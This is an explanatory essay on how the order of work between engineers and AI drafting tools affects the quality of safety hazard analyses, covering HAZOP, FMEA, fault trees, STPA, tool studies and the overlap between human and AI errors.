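# How the design of human-AI workflows changes the quality of engineering analysis

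## Background: engineering analysis, workflow choices and the measurement of a team

Engineering analysis is the work of finding out, before anyone relies on a system, how it will behave and how it could fail. Much of this work produces documents, such as tables of failures, diagrams of causes and lists of dangerous conditions. Other people use these documents to decide whether to build, license or operate the system. AI systems can now draft the same documents. Most of these AI systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response to a request.

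An engineer working with an AI system has to choose a workflow, which sets who does each part of an analysis, in what order, and when each party sees the other's output. The same engineer and AI may produce a better analysis under one workflow than under another. Hazard analysis matters most here, because an omission can lead to deaths.

### Hazard analysis

Before a system goes into use, engineers carry out a hazard analysis, which is a structured search for the ways the system could cause harm. *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, published by the standards body International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016), defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", where harm includes injury and damage to property or the environment. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss if conditions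 around it are at their worst. Under this narrower definition, a broken sensor is a cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, so two engineers who notice the same things can report different numbers of hazards if they use different definitions.

In a simple example, a tank stores a flammable liquid. A pump fills it through an inlet valve, a sensor measures the level, and a controller closes the valve when the liquid reaches a set mark. The hazard is that the liquid overflows where a spark could ignite it. This could happen if the sensor sticks at a low reading, the valve jams open, or a driver starts a second delivery by hand while the controller is off for maintenance. Analysts have to find these causes and make sure each has a safeguard, such as a second sensor that stops the pump independently of the first.

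Engineers have several standard methods for the search. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of specialists under a trained leader divides the design into parts and states what each part is meant to do. The team then applies guide words such as NO, MORE, LESS and REVERSE to each property of each part and looks for the causes and consequences of every credible deviation. Applying MORE to the tank's level leads the team directly to the overfill.

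Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the components. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure's effects on the rest of the system. For example, a sensor stuck at a low reading leaves the valve open, and the tank overflows. Fault tree analysis (FTA) works downward from the unwanted event, breaking it into causes linked by AND and OR. The tank overflows if liquid keeps coming in AND the shut-off does not work, and the shut-off does not work if the sensor sticks OR the valve jams.

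System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analysts name the losses and hazards, model the system as a set of control loops, and ask whether each command could be dangerous if it is missing, given at all, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then look for scenarios that would explain each dangerous command. For example, the tank's controller might average the level over a full minute and so close the valve too late, even though every component works as specified.

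Leveson and Thomas give a real case of this kind, the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in its legs, meant to detect touchdown, gave false signals as the legs unfolded. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, even though no part had broken. According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA has found every scenario that the older methods found, and many more, in all comparisons so far. Leveson developed STPA, so the claim needs independent support. If the claim is even partly right, the hazards a team finds depend on the method it picked as well as on the system.

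### Why quality is hard to measure

The natural measure of a hazard analysis is its recall, the share of real hazards that it finds. Anyone can raise recall by listing every imaginable hazard, so the team also needs to count false alarms. A false alarm is a reported hazard that is not real or does not matter, and each one takes time that the team could have spent on a real hazard.

Calculating recall requires the full list of hazards, which nobody has. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, Siddique (2026) argues that no one can verify before deployment that an analysis is complete. Incidents reveal new failure modes, often years after the design is final, and companies tend to keep incident records private for fear of liability. In an aircraft battery case described in the STPA handbook, for example, the manufacturer had calculated that a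 battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The battery malfunction also cut power to the aircraft's smoke-clearing system, so its valves could not move.

Experts also disagree, and Siddique argues that they often do so legitimately. He says that five experienced engineers analysing the same system will draw five different fault trees, because they divide the system differently and have seen different things go wrong. Severity also depends on the setting. An unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia. Siddique argues from the nature of the work and has no data on how much engineers diverge. Even so, such disagreement affects how recall is measured, because an experimenter can measure it only against a reference list that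 somebody has drawn up. A participant who finds a real hazard that is not on the list gets no credit for it, and the finding may even be counted as a false alarm.

Workflows are easier to reason about using a hypothetical system with exactly 100 real hazards, of which an engineer working alone finds 85 and an AI working alone finds 65. These figures come from Siddique, who assumes rates of 0.85 and 0.65 to illustrate his model; nobody has measured them. Recall counts every hazard equally, so the engineer's 15 misses could all be trivial or could include one that kills someone. The two totals also don't determine how many of those 15 the AI finds, which could be anywhere from none to all.

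### The choices in a workflow

The designer of a human-AI workflow decides who does each task, who goes first, and when the engineer sees the AI's output. The last two decisions are easy to confuse. An AI can finish its analysis on Monday without influencing the engineer's work on Tuesday, as long as the engineer records a result before opening the AI's file.

Four workflows cover most of the possibilities. In an AI-first workflow, which Siddique calls Serial Dependency, the AI produces an analysis and the engineer reviews it. In a human-first workflow (his Human-Initiated Exploration), the engineer completes and records an analysis before seeing any AI output, and the AI then looks for gaps. In parallel analysis (his Independent Analysis), the engineer and the AI work without seeing each other's output, and someone merges the results. In divided work, the engineer handles some tasks or cases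 and the AI handles others. One form is Siddique's Tool Augmentation, in which the AI only formats documents, fills in templates and checks cross-references to standards.

The order matters because of two well-known effects on human judgement. Anchoring is the influence of an answer already seen on a later judgement. If the AI's draft traces the tank overfill to the sensor and the valve, a reviewer may keep thinking about hardware and never consider the driver with the second delivery. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine and so accept its wrong output or miss what it fails to flag. For example, a reviewer may accept the false statement that the drain can carry away any overflow. The two effects overlap, since either could lead a reviewer to overlook the driver. Siddique's term "competence shadow" refers to the narrowing of an engineer's reasoning after seeing an AI-generated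 analysis, whichever effect causes it.

### When a team counts as better

A claim that an engineer and AI "do better together" can mean that the team outperforms the human alone, or that it outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first, weaker result human augmentation and the second human-AI synergy. If H, AI and HAI are the performance of the human, the AI and the team, augmentation requires HAI > H and synergy requires HAI > max(H, AI).

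If the engineer finds 85 hazards and the AI finds 65, the threshold in both tests is 85, because the engineer is the stronger party. If instead the AI finds 85 and the engineer 65, a team that finds 75 beats the engineer by ten but falls ten short of the AI. That result would count as a success in a study that compared the team only with the engineer.

Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the weaker test is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the task to the AI. This applies to much safety engineering, because a responsible person has to sign off. Organisations doing this work can still learn from comparing the team with the AI alone. If the AI alone does better, the engineers are discarding or overruling good findings.

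### What experiments up to 2023 found

The broadest evidence on both tests is the meta-analysis by the same three researchers, which pools results from separate experiments. They searched three databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several conditions or scored several outcomes. The statistical model accounted for the similarity between results from the same experiment.

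The experiments scored accuracy, error or quality in different units. To put them on one scale the researchers used Hedges' g:

g = J × (team average − baseline average) / standard deviation

Here J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The average human-AI team did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but clearly better than the human alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74). The AI alone outperformed the human alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons, so a team could easily improve on its human member and still do worse than the AI alone. The gain over humans alone may be somewhat overestimated, because the researchers found signs that studies with a positive result on this comparison were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the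 comparison with the better of the two.

Results varied greatly around these averages. Almost all of the variation (97.7% for the comparison with the better party) came from something other than sampling error, and one source was whether the human or the AI was stronger alone. On average, the team outperformed both when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

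Two tasks from one set of experiments had contrasting results, though both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI's help they reached 69%, still below the AI alone. People alone classified images of birds with 81% accuracy, and with the AI's help they reached 90%, better than either alone. Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

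The engineer with 85 hazards is stronger than the AI with 65, so their team should gain if this pattern holds. At least one experiment in the collection had the opposite result. An AI wrote summaries of online posts and people edited them, which is effectively an AI-first workflow. People who wrote their own summaries scored 5.8 out of 7, the AI alone 4.7, and the edited drafts 5.5. Siddique's model likewise predicts a loss when the stronger engineer reviews the weaker AI's draft. The pooled figures in the meta-analysis cannot show whether the order of work matters. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, but the researchers did not record whether people formed their own answer before they saw the AI's.

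Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the human and the AI in advance, so there was little to pool on the division of labour. One was the summary experiment. In another, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI that then assessed their patients; the combination was 93% accurate, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, an AI classified the images on which it estimated it would be more reliable than a person and passed on the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. The pooled effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is wide enough to include a loss or a large gain. Explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence, two features on which designers have spent much effort, made no significant difference.

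The results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose among options or gave a number, teams did worse than the better party by 0.27. In creation tasks, where the answer was open-ended, teams did better by 0.19, but the interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48) and the estimate rests on 34 effect sizes, compared with 336 for decisions. Hazard analysis involves both kinds of task, since listing the ways a tank can overflow is open-ended and rating the severity of each is a decision. The loss found in decision tasks therefore applies most directly to the rating. There is little evidence on the listing, even though missing a hazard at that stage can cause harm.

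All of this describes older systems. Simple statistical models accounted for much of the deficit (g = −0.59), while teams with deep-learning systems (many-layered neural networks) roughly matched the better party (−0.02). The deficit was also concentrated in the earlier papers, with g = −0.56 for 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, compared with 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues think this may show progress, though slower than that of the AI systems themselves. Language models that can draft a whole hazard analysis differ from most of the systems in these experiments in both output and capability. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that they suit collaboration better, because a person can draft, edit and rework a text with them over several rounds. Too few of the pooled experiments involved this kind of work to show whether she is right.

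## Who should go first: the case for an AI draft and the case for the engineer's own first pass

Every team that uses AI in a hazard analysis has to decide whether the AI or the engineer goes first, and the pooled experiments offer little guidance. In research on such tools, the AI mostly goes first. Siddique calls this workflow the field's "unexamined default" and reports that some vendors promise to cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. He thinks the default is a mistake. The people who build drafting tools favor it mainly because a hazard analysis is so much work.

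### The case for an AI draft

A hazard analysis can grow much faster than the system it covers. In STPA, the analyst checks each command for four ways it could be dangerous, called unsafe control actions, and then looks for four kinds of scenario that could lead to each one. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that engineers may have to write 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios for a small system with 5 components and 20 commands.

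FMEA has the same problem in car software. According to *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis*, the industry's standard platform has 128 software modules, and one table for one pair of modules typically takes 4 to 8 engineering hours. That estimate comes from industry experience, not a timed study. Covering every pair would take more than 8,000 tables and at least 32,000 hours. Many modules never interact, so the real total is smaller, but even a tenth of those hours would occupy two engineers for a year.

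Designs also change during the analysis, and each change can force the engineers to redo part of it. Mario Trapp's team at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is building an AI "safety companion". In the institute's *Interview with Mario Trapp and Florian Geissler*, he says that systems are growing more complex while development cycles get shorter. He doubts that people can keep up by hand, though he still wants a responsible person to check the result. In *Welcome Your New AI Teammate*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2024) had the same motive for automating as much as they could of the hazard and risk assessment for autonomous vehicles, and they also kept expert review.

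Supporters of an AI draft expect it to be more evenly thorough as well as faster. An engineer who fills in 320 rows will probably give the last ones less thought than the first, and may skip a combination that looks harmless. Raeisdanaei and colleagues found gaps of this sort in the STPA handbook. They took 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five of the handbook's worked examples and used a language model to judge which pairs belonged together. The model identified every link that the handbook marks and proposed others, some of which were plainly right. In the radiation therapy example, the handbook does not link the hazard of a non-patient receiving unnecessary radiation to the loss that covers injury to patients and non-patients. They also argue that a model can offset an engineer's confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, which here is usually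 that the design is safe.

A draft also has to be easy to check, or the engineer loses the time it saved, as Florian Butsch argues in Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*. He agrees with critics that free-form chat is poorly suited to safety work, because its answers change format between runs and nobody can trace them back to the inputs. If the tool always returns the same kind of table, an engineer can scan it quickly, compare it with the previous version and see which items still need a decision.

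When the AI drafts first, the engineer can spend their time on the work that needs an engineer. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which the model supplies breadth and recall and the engineer supplies judgement. This arrangement also improves with each new model. A stronger model may produce a fuller draft from the same prompt, while an engineer's own first pass will take about as long next year as it does now.

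### How the drafting tools work

Most of these tools alternate between the AI's work and the engineer's checks instead of producing a whole analysis in one step. Two tools from the Fraunhofer institutes support hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure in which engineers list hazards, rate the risk of each and decide how strong the safeguards must be.

Fraunhofer IKS's assistant, AS-PHALT, divides the procedure into three phases. In the first, the engineer briefly describes the system and its surroundings, and the tool turns the description into requirements for what the system should do. The engineer corrects these before the next phase. For the tank, the engineer can point out here that drivers can start a delivery by hand. In the second phase, the tool uses the corrected requirements and hazard categories from safety standards to list possible hazards. The engineer deletes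 duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the rest. In the third phase, the tool proposes ratings for how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed, how probable the event is and whether people could avoid it. It uses these ratings to calculate a safety integrity level, which sets how dependable the safeguard has to be.

LASAR, from a sister institute, focuses on the situations in which a car might meet a hazard. Fraunhofer IESE's *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)* describes how a language model sorts a catalogue of driving situations by whether they are relevant to the system being analysed, and the engineer checks the result. For each hazard in each relevant situation, the model suggests ratings for severity, exposure and controllability (whether the driver could still prevent the harm), with its reasoning and real-world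 examples. The engineer approves or changes the ratings, and the tool enters them in the HARA table.

Fraunhofer IESE says that engineers felt more confident in the quality of the HARA because of the reasoning and examples. Confidence is a weak measure of quality, since a persuasive explanation can raise it whether or not the rating is right. Raeisdanaei and colleagues doubt that language models can reason well about severity, and prefer to use them to identify what could go wrong. In the sorting step, a situation that the model wrongly marks as irrelevant will drop out of the analysis unless the engineer reads the rejected list as carefully as the accepted one.

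Tetteh and colleagues tried to make the tool do some of the sceptical checking an engineer would do. Their STPA system starts from a short description that the engineer writes, including the system's likely commands. A language model then proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. For every command of every controller, ordinary program code creates four slots, one for each way the command could be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies, so it can't silently skip one. Further code checks the finished analysis for vague words such as "adequate", for standards that are not on a reference list and for claims that the analysis is complete. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF for circulation until the engineer writes a justification, which is kept on file.

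The model also works under 21 written rules. Some require it to present its analysis as a starting point, ask after each major part what the engineer would add, remove or explain further, and invite the engineer to name hazards it may have missed. To test the rules, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests that were likely to provoke bad behaviour, such as invented citations or overconfident verdicts. The rules improved the model's average score from 1.03 to 1.85 on a scale from 0 to 2. No engineers took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether engineers who are invited to challenge the findings actually do so.

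The slots also guarantee full coverage only of the control structure that the model draws. If neither the engineer's short description nor the model's diagram includes the delivery driver, the code creates no slots for the driver's commands, and the finished table omits the second delivery even though every slot is filled.

### How good the drafts have been

Early results were discouraging. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite two previous studies in which at most about half of the model's output was correct. Researchers at the University of York built a fault-tree assistant on GPT-4 and found that its analysis was superficial and got the failure logic wrong.

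Later studies report anything from 19 to 98 percent of items correct, depending on the task, who judges the items and what they count as correct. The low figure comes from *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini) the same prompt and the same drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments, asked for a complete HAZOP worksheet, and compared the results with one prepared by experts. The models' worksheets closely resembled the experts', all scoring above 86 percent on F1, a measure that combines the share of the reference a model reproduces with the share of its output that matches the reference. But only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were valid in meaning.

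Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 of those would be sound, and the reviewer would have to reject more than 20. The suggested safeguards also leaned heavily towards procedures. For the tank, this would mean telling the driver to check the level, even though a second sensor would be more dependable. The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, but paying an engineer to sort the entries costs far more.

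Raeisdanaei and colleagues obtained the high figure with a workflow in which engineers did more of the analysis. The engineers defined the losses and hazards and drew the control structure, then gave all of this to GPT-4o before it drafted anything. For an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook, the model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios both correct and useful. Part of the difference from the HAZOP study may come from the better starting material. The researchers acknowledge that the model may also have seen the handbook during training.

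Their scoring was generous, too. The prompt included hazards from several of the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios dealt with these instead of the braking system. One describes a satellite that fails to collect scientific data because of a communication error. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. The researchers defend this by arguing that STPA allows a scenario to link directly to a hazard, but a team working on aircraft brakes would have no use for the satellite scenario.

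*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025) shows only that an expert who already knows the answer to a risk analysis can steer ChatGPT to it. The study used ChatGPT with GPT-4-Turbo to analyse a motorised gate, an autonomous transport vehicle, a weaving machine and a rotary printing press under ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. For each machine, a published report already gave the required performance level, a grade from a to e for how reliable a safety function must be. The procedure had experts compare ChatGPT's answer with the known grade, explain any discrepancy and prompt again until the two matched. The complete agreement Iyenghar reports therefore does not measure how well ChatGPT would do in a new project, where nobody has the answer in advance.

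The experts in the same study rated the outputs 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for time efficiency, so practitioners seem to have found the tool pleasant and quick. However, the panel included people from the company where Iyenghar works.

None of these scores measures how many of a real project's hazards a draft misses. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* comes closest. It reports a test by the group behind AS-PHALT of a related tool on a case from collaborative manufacturing, where people and robots share a workspace. The tool adds relevant safety knowledge to the prompt, and engineers review the system description before it generates hazards. It produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but its list was less complete than the one experts produced without it. The case was limited,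 but the researchers were testing their own tool, so any bias would probably have favored it.

Two papers for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026 reach similarly cautious conclusions. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used elaborate prompts with worked examples and multi-step reasoning to analyse a portable water production system. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The authors see a role for language models in the early stages of hazard identification but warn that caution is still necessary elsewhere. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared AI-generated safety documents with those of experienced engineers and concluded that the models help most with documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge.

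Newer models would probably do better than these figures suggest, since GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo are well behind the best current models. Tetteh and colleagues provide some evidence on how much the model matters. They ran their tool on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The tool listed 45 unsafe control actions per system on average with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. In another test, they had the tool analyse its own design and searched the output for 8 principles they had derived for governing such tools. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together covered 3 of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 covered all 8.

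That supports the expectation that drafts will get fuller, but a longer list is not necessarily better. The search relied on keywords, and the researchers found that longer outputs scored more hits. No human experts scored the same analyses, so nobody knows how many of the 183 control actions were real dangers or which dangers were missing.

### The case for the engineer's own first pass

Supporters of the human-first workflow can accept that AI drafts are useful and will improve, because their objection is to how a draft affects the engineer who reads it. Siddique argues that a draft fixes what counts as a relevant failure before the engineer has thought about it. For his home-care robot, an AI with general knowledge of robotics might organise the hazards around mechanical failure and collisions. Each entry could be correct, and an engineer could easily add another mechanical failure. But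 the engineer would find it much harder to ask what happens when a person with dementia misunderstands the robot, because that question belongs to a different way of dividing up the problem.

This matters more in safety engineering than in tasks with one right answer. If experienced engineers draw different fault trees, as Siddique believes, each tree may include something the others miss. Five engineers who start from the same draft may well lose some of that variety.

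Checking a draft also takes time that the engineer could spend searching for what it omits. Siddique points out that checking a list has an end, makes visible progress and reliably turns up errors, while searching for something nobody has listed may take hours and produce nothing. A busy engineer will therefore tend to check first and run out of time to search. Longer drafts make this worse. At two minutes per entry, a reviewer would need about six hours to check 183 unsafe control actions before looking for any that are missing.

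Engineers who only check an AI draft can miss what it leaves out. *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) describes a request to Microsoft Copilot for a fault tree of a system that needs any two of its three redundant components, A, B and C, to work. The system fails if A and B fail, if A and C fail, or if B and C fail. Copilot's tree included the first two combinations but omitted the third. A reviewer checking the tree branch by branch would find every branch correct, but an engineer who had already written down the three pairs would immediately see that one was missing. Current models are unlikely to make this mistake, and most engineers would notice it in a tree this small, but the same kind of omission would be much harder to see in a tree with hundreds of branches.

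Writing the analysis first also protects findings on which the engineer and the AI disagree. Siddique expects engineers to doubt themselves when they think of a hazard that the AI did not list, because the AI seems to draw on many more analyses than they have seen. If they have already recorded the hazard, someone has to deliberately decide to remove it.

A dated record of the engineer's first analysis also helps the people who approve the final one. Siddique describes two FMEA tables that look identical, one from an engineer who reasoned through the failures and used AI only for formatting, the other from an AI whose entries the engineer accepted with little independent thought. An assessor cannot tell them apart by reading them, but can with a dated first analysis, which shows what the engineer knew before seeing any AI output. The organisation can also use it to count what the AI added.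 The logs in Tetteh and colleagues' tool record what the model wrote and when an engineer overrode a check, but not what the engineer would have found alone.

Engineers also learn from doing the analysis. In *When AI Meets Fault Tree Analysis*, published by Isograph, a company that works on fault tree analysis, David Wiseman argues that building a fault tree teaches the engineer how the system behaves, and that AI should support this process, not shorten it. An engineer who has built the tree is better prepared to judge later design changes and the AI's suggestions. This is a practitioner's argument without measurements, but a comparison of finished documents would miss what the engineer learned.

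Shentu and Trapp (2026), in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, describe an assistant for this workflow that suggests further causes for the events in an existing fault tree. They demonstrate it on a car's lane-keeping system. They chose this approach over asking a language model for a complete tree because they consider it essential that the analyst "still drives the analysis". In the tank example, the engineer might have written that the shut-off fails if the sensor sticks or the valve jams, and the assistant could then suggest that the controller is off for maintenance. Trapp doubts that safety engineers can keep up without automation, but he and Shentu want the AI support to come after the engineer has set the direction.

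Builders of drafting tools respond to these objections by pointing to two safeguards. Engineers approve the system description before the AI lists any hazards, and Tetteh and colleagues' model repeatedly prompts them to look for what it has missed. These measures should help, and an engineer who defines the losses and draws the control structure has already done much of the framing. But the prompt to look further comes after the engineer has seen the list, and Siddique claims that the list has already narrowed the search by then. Experiments on seeing an AI's answer first, most of them from medicine, test that claim directly.

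Supporters of the two workflows also disagree about what better models will change. Siddique thinks AI systems mainly lack operational experience, a feel for context and calibrated judgement, which engineers acquire by making predictions and seeing what happens. He does not expect more documents to supply these, but he leaves open whether future systems could approximate them. If they could, AI drafts would contain fewer omissions for a reviewer to miss, and the case for the engineer's own first pass would weaken.

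### What each order costs

The main drawback of an AI draft is that it can omit a hazard without anyone noticing. Reviewers can question a false entry they see on the page, but nothing there prompts them to look for a missing hazard. This makes the omissions hard to weigh against the time saved, because the team sees right away how many hours it saved but not which hazards it missed. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule, taking away the time a careful reviewer would have spent looking for missing hazards.

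A first pass by the engineer is certain to take time and effort, because the team must do a full manual analysis and then review the AI's additions. If those additions are as unreliable as the scenarios in Lee and colleagues' study, the engineer will reject most of them. A complete first pass may be impossible for the car-software platform, which has thousands of possible module pairs, and requiring one could lead engineers to rush their analyses just to gain access to the AI.

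An engineer who goes first can also pass blind spots on to the AI. Siddique notes that an assistant such as Shentu and Trapp's may anchor on the tree it receives. If the engineer has divided the tank system into sensor, valve and controller, the assistant will tend to suggest more ways for those three to fail, and the tree may still omit the driver. An AI that starts without the engineer's tree would be more likely to include him.

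The effort required of engineers who go first depends partly on how much of the analysis they must do before the AI starts. In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' workflow, the AI starts only when the work becomes a long enumeration, so the engineers decide how to divide the problem and don't have to write hundreds of scenarios by hand. They still see the unsafe control actions the AI lists before adding their own, so that part of the search is still AI-first.

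## The case for separate analyses that are merged at the end

In parallel analysis, the engineer and the AI work separately until someone merges their lists, so neither can pass blind spots on to the other. The merged list omits a hazard only if both missed it. Engineers call this redundancy, and it is the reason a tank with two independent level sensors overfills only if both fail. Parallel analysis takes the engineer as much work as the human-first workflow.

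### Radpour's case for an imperfect AI

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses redundancy to argue that an AI can improve safety even if it misses many hazards. The paper responds to LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise dangers in scientific laboratories. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because they did not exceed 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. Laboratories also have researchers, who miss hazards when tired, absorbed in a task or used to a risky routine. On this view, evaluators should ask how much safer those researchers are with the AI.

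Suppose a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%. The researcher misses 20%, and if the AI misses 30% of those, the two together miss 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. With a weaker AI that finds 60%, they miss 8%. Radpour gives the example of a tired researcher on a night shift who finds only half the hazards. Adding the AI that finds 70% cuts the share missed from 50% to 15%. All of these detection rates are hypothetical.

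The multiplication is valid only if the AI is as likely to catch a hazard that the researcher missed as any other hazard. Radpour expects this to be roughly true because a language model does not get tired or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. That is a good reason to expect an AI to catch lapses, such as an engineer forgetting the jammed valve at the end of a long day, but a weaker reason to expect it to catch hazards that nobody thought to look for. If the tank's documents never mention that drivers can start a delivery by hand, the AI and a well-rested engineer may both miss the second delivery.

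Radpour accepts that people who defer to the AI will make the same errors as the AI, and that the gain depends on whether they act on its warnings. The paper therefore proposes that, in addition to the AI's accuracy, evaluators measure how often the human and the AI miss the same hazards and how often people follow the AI's prompts.

### How shared misses reduce the gain

The benefit of merging depends heavily on whether the AI's misses are independent of the engineer's. In the hypothetical system with 100 hazards, the engineer finds 85 and the AI finds 65. If their misses are independent, the AI also misses 35% of the 15 hazards the engineer missed. Together they then miss 0.15 × 0.35 = 5.25% of all hazards, so the AI adds almost 10 to the engineer's 85.

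If they tend to miss the same hazards, the multiplication gives too low a figure. Statisticians measure this tendency with phi (φ), a correlation coefficient for yes-or-no outcomes. Phi is 0 when the engineer's misses reveal nothing about the AI's, and positive when the two tend to miss the same hazards. If the engineer misses a share *a* and the AI a share *b*, then:

share both miss = a × b + φ × √(a × (1 − a) × b × (1 − b))

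The first term is the result for independent misses, and the second adds the extra overlap. The square root converts the unitless phi into a share of hazards. Its value here is √(0.15 × 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.17, so each 0.1 increase in phi leaves another 1.7 hazards unfound. At φ = 0.3, the extra overlap adds 5.1 percentage points, so about 10.4% of hazards stay unfound and the AI finds fewer than 5 additional hazards instead of almost 10.

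Near φ = 0.57, the second term reaches 9.75 points and the total reaches 15%. At that point, the AI misses every hazard the engineer misses, so it adds nothing, even though it still finds 65 hazards. φ cannot be higher with these detection rates, because the two cannot both miss more hazards than the engineer misses alone.

The same formula shows how Radpour's examples change with a phi of 0.3:

| Human finds | AI finds | Human alone misses | Both miss, φ = 0 | Both miss, φ = 0.3 |
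|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 8.0% | 13.9% |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 6.0% | 11.5% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 15.0% | 21.9% |
| 85% | 65% | 15% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

The AI still helps in every row, and helps most when the human is performing badly. For a competent engineer, a moderate correlation removes about half the benefit. Siddique has his own formula for parallel analysis, which is part of his model of all four workflows.

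### Why an engineer and an AI miss the same hazards

Two analysts who never communicate can still have correlated misses, because some hazards are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the 100 hazards are easy and half are hard. The engineer misses 5% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, while the AI misses 15% and 55%. Their overall miss rates are still 15% and 35%, and their misses are independent within each half. But both miss the same hazard 7.25% of the time, not 5.25%, because each misses more of the hard ones.

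Shared material adds to the overlap between the two analyses. The engineer and the AI usually work from the same system description, so an error or omission in it affects both. If they follow the same standard, they will probably check the same categories of failure. The engineer may also have studied some of the published texts the AI learned from. A team can reduce this overlap by giving the AI different material, such as incident reports from similar plants, or by having the engineer watch a delivery at the tank instead of relying on the drawings.

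Seeing an AI's answers can also make people's errors overlap more with the AI's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to judge AI outputs and answer factual and reasoning questions, with and without an AI's help. Without help, groups of three were right on 36.7% of the questions that the model Sonnet got wrong. When they saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers, this fell to 20.6%. Their accuracy on all questions fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, so a team that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed the loss. The comparison was observational, so something other than the AI's help may explain part of the drop.

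### How much human and AI errors overlap

Recent measurements of the overlap between human and AI errors come from tasks quite unlike hazard analysis, but they suggest plausible values. Shi and colleagues had 416 people answer 3,957 questions. Without AI help, the groups were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22%, whereas independent errors would have produced 13%. On the questions held back for testing, the correlation between errors (phi) was 0.41 for people and models and 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

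*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well people and AI models detect synthetic legal evidence, found a correlation of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any single model across 999 images. The four models correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.66 to 0.84.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) also found that human and language-model errors were positively correlated in predictions of real events and social science results. Prompting the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

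People and AI sometimes make nearly independent errors. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research proposals. The pair and the majority vote were both wrong on 22.5% of the proposals, close to the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent. But the sample is small, and the experts were right on only 42% of the proposals, so they are hardly comparable to an engineer who finds 85% of hazards.

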